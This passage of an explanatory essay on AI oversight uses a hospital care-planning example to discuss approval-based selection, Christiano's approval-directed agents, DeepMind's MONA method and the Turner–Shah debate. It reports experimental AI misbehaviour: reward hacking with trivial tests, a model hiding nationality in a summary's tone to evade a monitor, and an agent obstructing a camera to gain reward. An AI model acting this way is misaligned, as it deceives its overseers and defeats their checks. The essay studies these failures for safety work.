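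A new panel of nurses could score the winning plan again. This would remove chance errors, such as those a nurse makes on a bad morning, but not errors common to nurses who read drafts. Similarly, the hospital could choose a plan by replaying the candidates on one hundred patients' records, then check the winner on another hundred. This would expose a plan that happened to suit the first hundred patients, but not a harm that the replay method always misses.

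Training an AI system on a signal weakens that signal as a check more than ranking plans by it does, because training changes what the system writes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which favours the resistant bacteria. If the hospital's developer trains the system on the replay scores, later drafts may score well on last winter's patients for reasons unrelated to good care.

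Vetoing plans is also a form of selection. Suppose the replay wrongly passes one bad plan in ten. If the reward model keeps putting forward bad plans and the managers try the next one after each rejection, there is a 65 per cent chance that one of the first ten will pass. The hospital should decide in advance how many rejections it will allow, perhaps two, before it stops to find out what is wrong with the drafts.

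Rotating the signals used to choose and check plans can help if the hospital only ranks drafts. It could choose with the nurses' marks this year and check with the replay, then swap them next year. Last year's ranking signal can serve as a check again because ranking hasn't changed what the AI system writes. But a signal used in training stays compromised as a check on that system and any later version built from it, because the system keeps what it has learned. Rotating training signals would eventually compromise them all.

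The best signals to hold back for checking are those whose errors differ from approval's, that the plan's author cannot easily influence, and that are of little use for choosing plans. The regional record of returning patients meets all three conditions. It arrives months after the choice, so the hospital loses nothing by keeping it out of the ranking. Patients' discomfort ratings are a good second option. The nurse readers' marks arrive quickly and share some of the managers' errors, so they are more useful for choosing plans than for checking them. The hospital should also keep the held-back records out of the material it sends to the AI system's developer.

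### Agents that act on predicted approval

These remedies change what people do with the AI system's drafts, but not the system itself. Researchers disagree about what kind of system should produce the plans, and in particular whether it should aim for approval at all.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, thinks it could. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes an agent called Arthur that estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the real Hugh seldom has to rate anything, Arthur can imagine him having several hours, assistants and powerful computers for every decision.

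Christiano argues that having a machine choose actions by human approval would fail more gently than giving it a goal. In his example, Hugh is the human overseer and Arthur is the machine. If Hugh rates actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur makes less effort but does not pursue a distorted goal against his wishes. Hugh can also approve of changes to Arthur, including ones that correct earlier mistakes. The drawback is that Arthur does something only if it looks good to both of them, so Arthur will not carry out a brilliant plan that Hugh cannot appreciate.

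The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Managers who only name the best of several plans would encourage the same recklessness about small risks of death. Hugh should instead give a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a slightly lower one to needless caution.

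Christiano accepts that Arthur, an agent that maximises Hugh's approval, might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly but has misunderstood. He suggests using Hugh's approval to choose the steps of Arthur's reasoning as well. Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, so Arthur would not carry one out. Christiano considers it an open question, and probably the most important one, whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without some part of it pursuing its own goals.

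### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, puts part of this idea into practice. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, a step earns only

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The agent can still take steps that will help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly prepares for a high reward later.

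Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned points if it passed those tests. An automatic judge rewarded tests for being correct but ignored whether they were thorough. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them. These programs earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The setting is rather artificial because the researchers had first instructed the model to program badly so that it had room to improve.

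In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both kinds of training brought the penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor detected almost nothing wrong in either case. But ordinary training had taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and raised doubts about the same figures when the teacher was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed at about the best possible without using nationality.

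The third was a toy world in which an agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped. Even when the overseer's foresight was very noisy, the researchers could find a planning horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. That horizon sometimes had to be longer than one step.

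MONA also avoids the problem of permanent training that Marklund and colleagues described. Under MONA, the system would compare only the marks for the coming week, which are 20 for launching the new procedure and 1 for more training, so it would launch the procedure.

The protection disappears when approval depends on what happens. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and rated the summary by whether the decision was right. The trained model soon learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone. A prediction market could have the same fault, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would bet on a high reward without reporting the problem.

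MONA addresses a different fault from the one in the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, where hindsight improved the chatbots' advice, so the two findings need not conflict. Hindsight exposes a single misleading answer, while MONA removes the reward for a series of steps that cheat only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot stop flattery or any other fault that takes only one step. When the managers choose one complete plan from a list, the whole plan is a single step, so MONA does not protect them. It would help a hospital that lets an AI system act every week and learn from the results.

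Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent trained this way is unlikely to find excellent moves that baffle its overseers. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time. They recommended monitoring those systems more closely instead, and presented MONA as preparation for more capable ones.

### Whether the agent looks for the evaluator's mistakes

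Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks an agent shouldn't aim for high evaluations, however good the evaluator is. If an agent aims for a high score on a plan to make diamonds, diamonds matter to it only as a way to get that score. If some plan would get a higher score by fooling the evaluator, the agent has an incentive to look for it, so one part of the design works to fool another part that is meant to resist being fooled.

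Turner accepts rating plans as a means to something else, as when someone thinks of a few plans and takes the one that feels best. To tell whether an agent cares about the rating itself, he suggests asking whether it would want the plan with the highest possible rating. An agent that cares about ratings would want it badly, while a person who wants diamonds might be curious about it but would suspect that a plan rated so highly was a trick. Turner would rather train agents to care about diamonds directly. He argues that their values could then be somewhat imperfect, because nothing in the agent would be searching for the imperfections.

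Rohin Shah, who helped develop MONA, replies that nearly every promising proposal he knows of uses people as a source of information about what is good, and then selects plans with that information. Turner's proposal does this too, but during training. If trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds, they will reward it and may produce an agent that wants pictures. Similarly, a hospital could reward empty beds because it mistook them for a sign that patients had recovered. An agent that learned the wrong value in this way would pursue it as hard as any other agent pursues a high score.

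Shah also thinks Turner demands too much of evaluators. An evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its remaining errors. It could examine not just the plan but also the reasoning behind it and the agent's training history. It could also refuse any plan that makes the agent more capable without strengthening the evaluator to match. Shah is not reassured that a real agent might consider only two or three plans, since much depends on how the agent came up with them.

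Turner and Shah disagree partly about which question to answer. Turner describes how a finished agent should think, and he allows that people may use evaluations to train it. Shah argues that a comparison of the two designs has to include the training. If Shah is right, Turner has shown that one design has a fault, but not that his own has fewer faults.

Steven Byrnes returned to Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents in 2026. He rejects Christiano's training scheme, in which people and AI systems together build stronger and stronger overseers, because he doubts it could ever produce very capable systems. But he thinks people show that approval-directed agents are possible. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would then approve of him. But Alex judges the trick by what Hugh would think of it now, and he imagines Hugh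 would be appalled, so he doesn't do it. This safeguard depends on the evaluator judging the plan before the plan has changed the evaluator.

At the hospital, this would rule out a plan to win the managers over with a flattering weekly report, as long as the imagined managers understood what the report was for. Byrnes recognises two difficulties that the researcher Abram Demski raised in 2018. The agent's picture of Hugh may differ from the real Hugh, and Hugh may be unable to judge ideas far beyond his knowledge. Byrnes says he does not yet know how to solve either. A reader of his essay added that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, nothing corrects it.

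Steiner would put the safeguard earlier, by giving whatever generates the plans its own robust standard of goodness. This is closer to Turner's position than to Christiano's, but Shah's question about training also applies, because someone has to teach the system that standard and check whether it has learned it.

Much of this depends on whether people can strengthen evaluators as fast as they strengthen the search for plans. Christiano hopes to improve the two together, with the agent's help, and Shah thinks that may be enough. At the hospital, an AI system can write a thousand more drafts overnight, while the replay team needs a day for each. But the managers decide how many drafts to compare, so they can limit the search until their evaluation has improved. A developer racing competitors may find it harder to limit its search.

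The other key question is whether an agent can use evaluations without making a good evaluation its goal. Christiano and Byrnes think this might be possible if the agent also judges its own reasoning by what the evaluator would approve of. Turner thinks the agent should want something other than a good evaluation. MONA does not settle the question, because its agents still have a reason to make each step look better than it is.

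Even if Turner and Steiner got the system they want, the hospital could undo much of the benefit by taking the highest-rated of 400 drafts. A well-intentioned system will sometimes write a bad draft by mistake, and managers who select this way are in effect searching for such mistakes. A better system does make the same amount of selection safer, though. If early discharge made up 0.2 per cent of the drafts instead of 2 per cent, it would win best-of-10 selection 2 per cent of the time instead of 18. With best-of-400, it would still win more than half the time.
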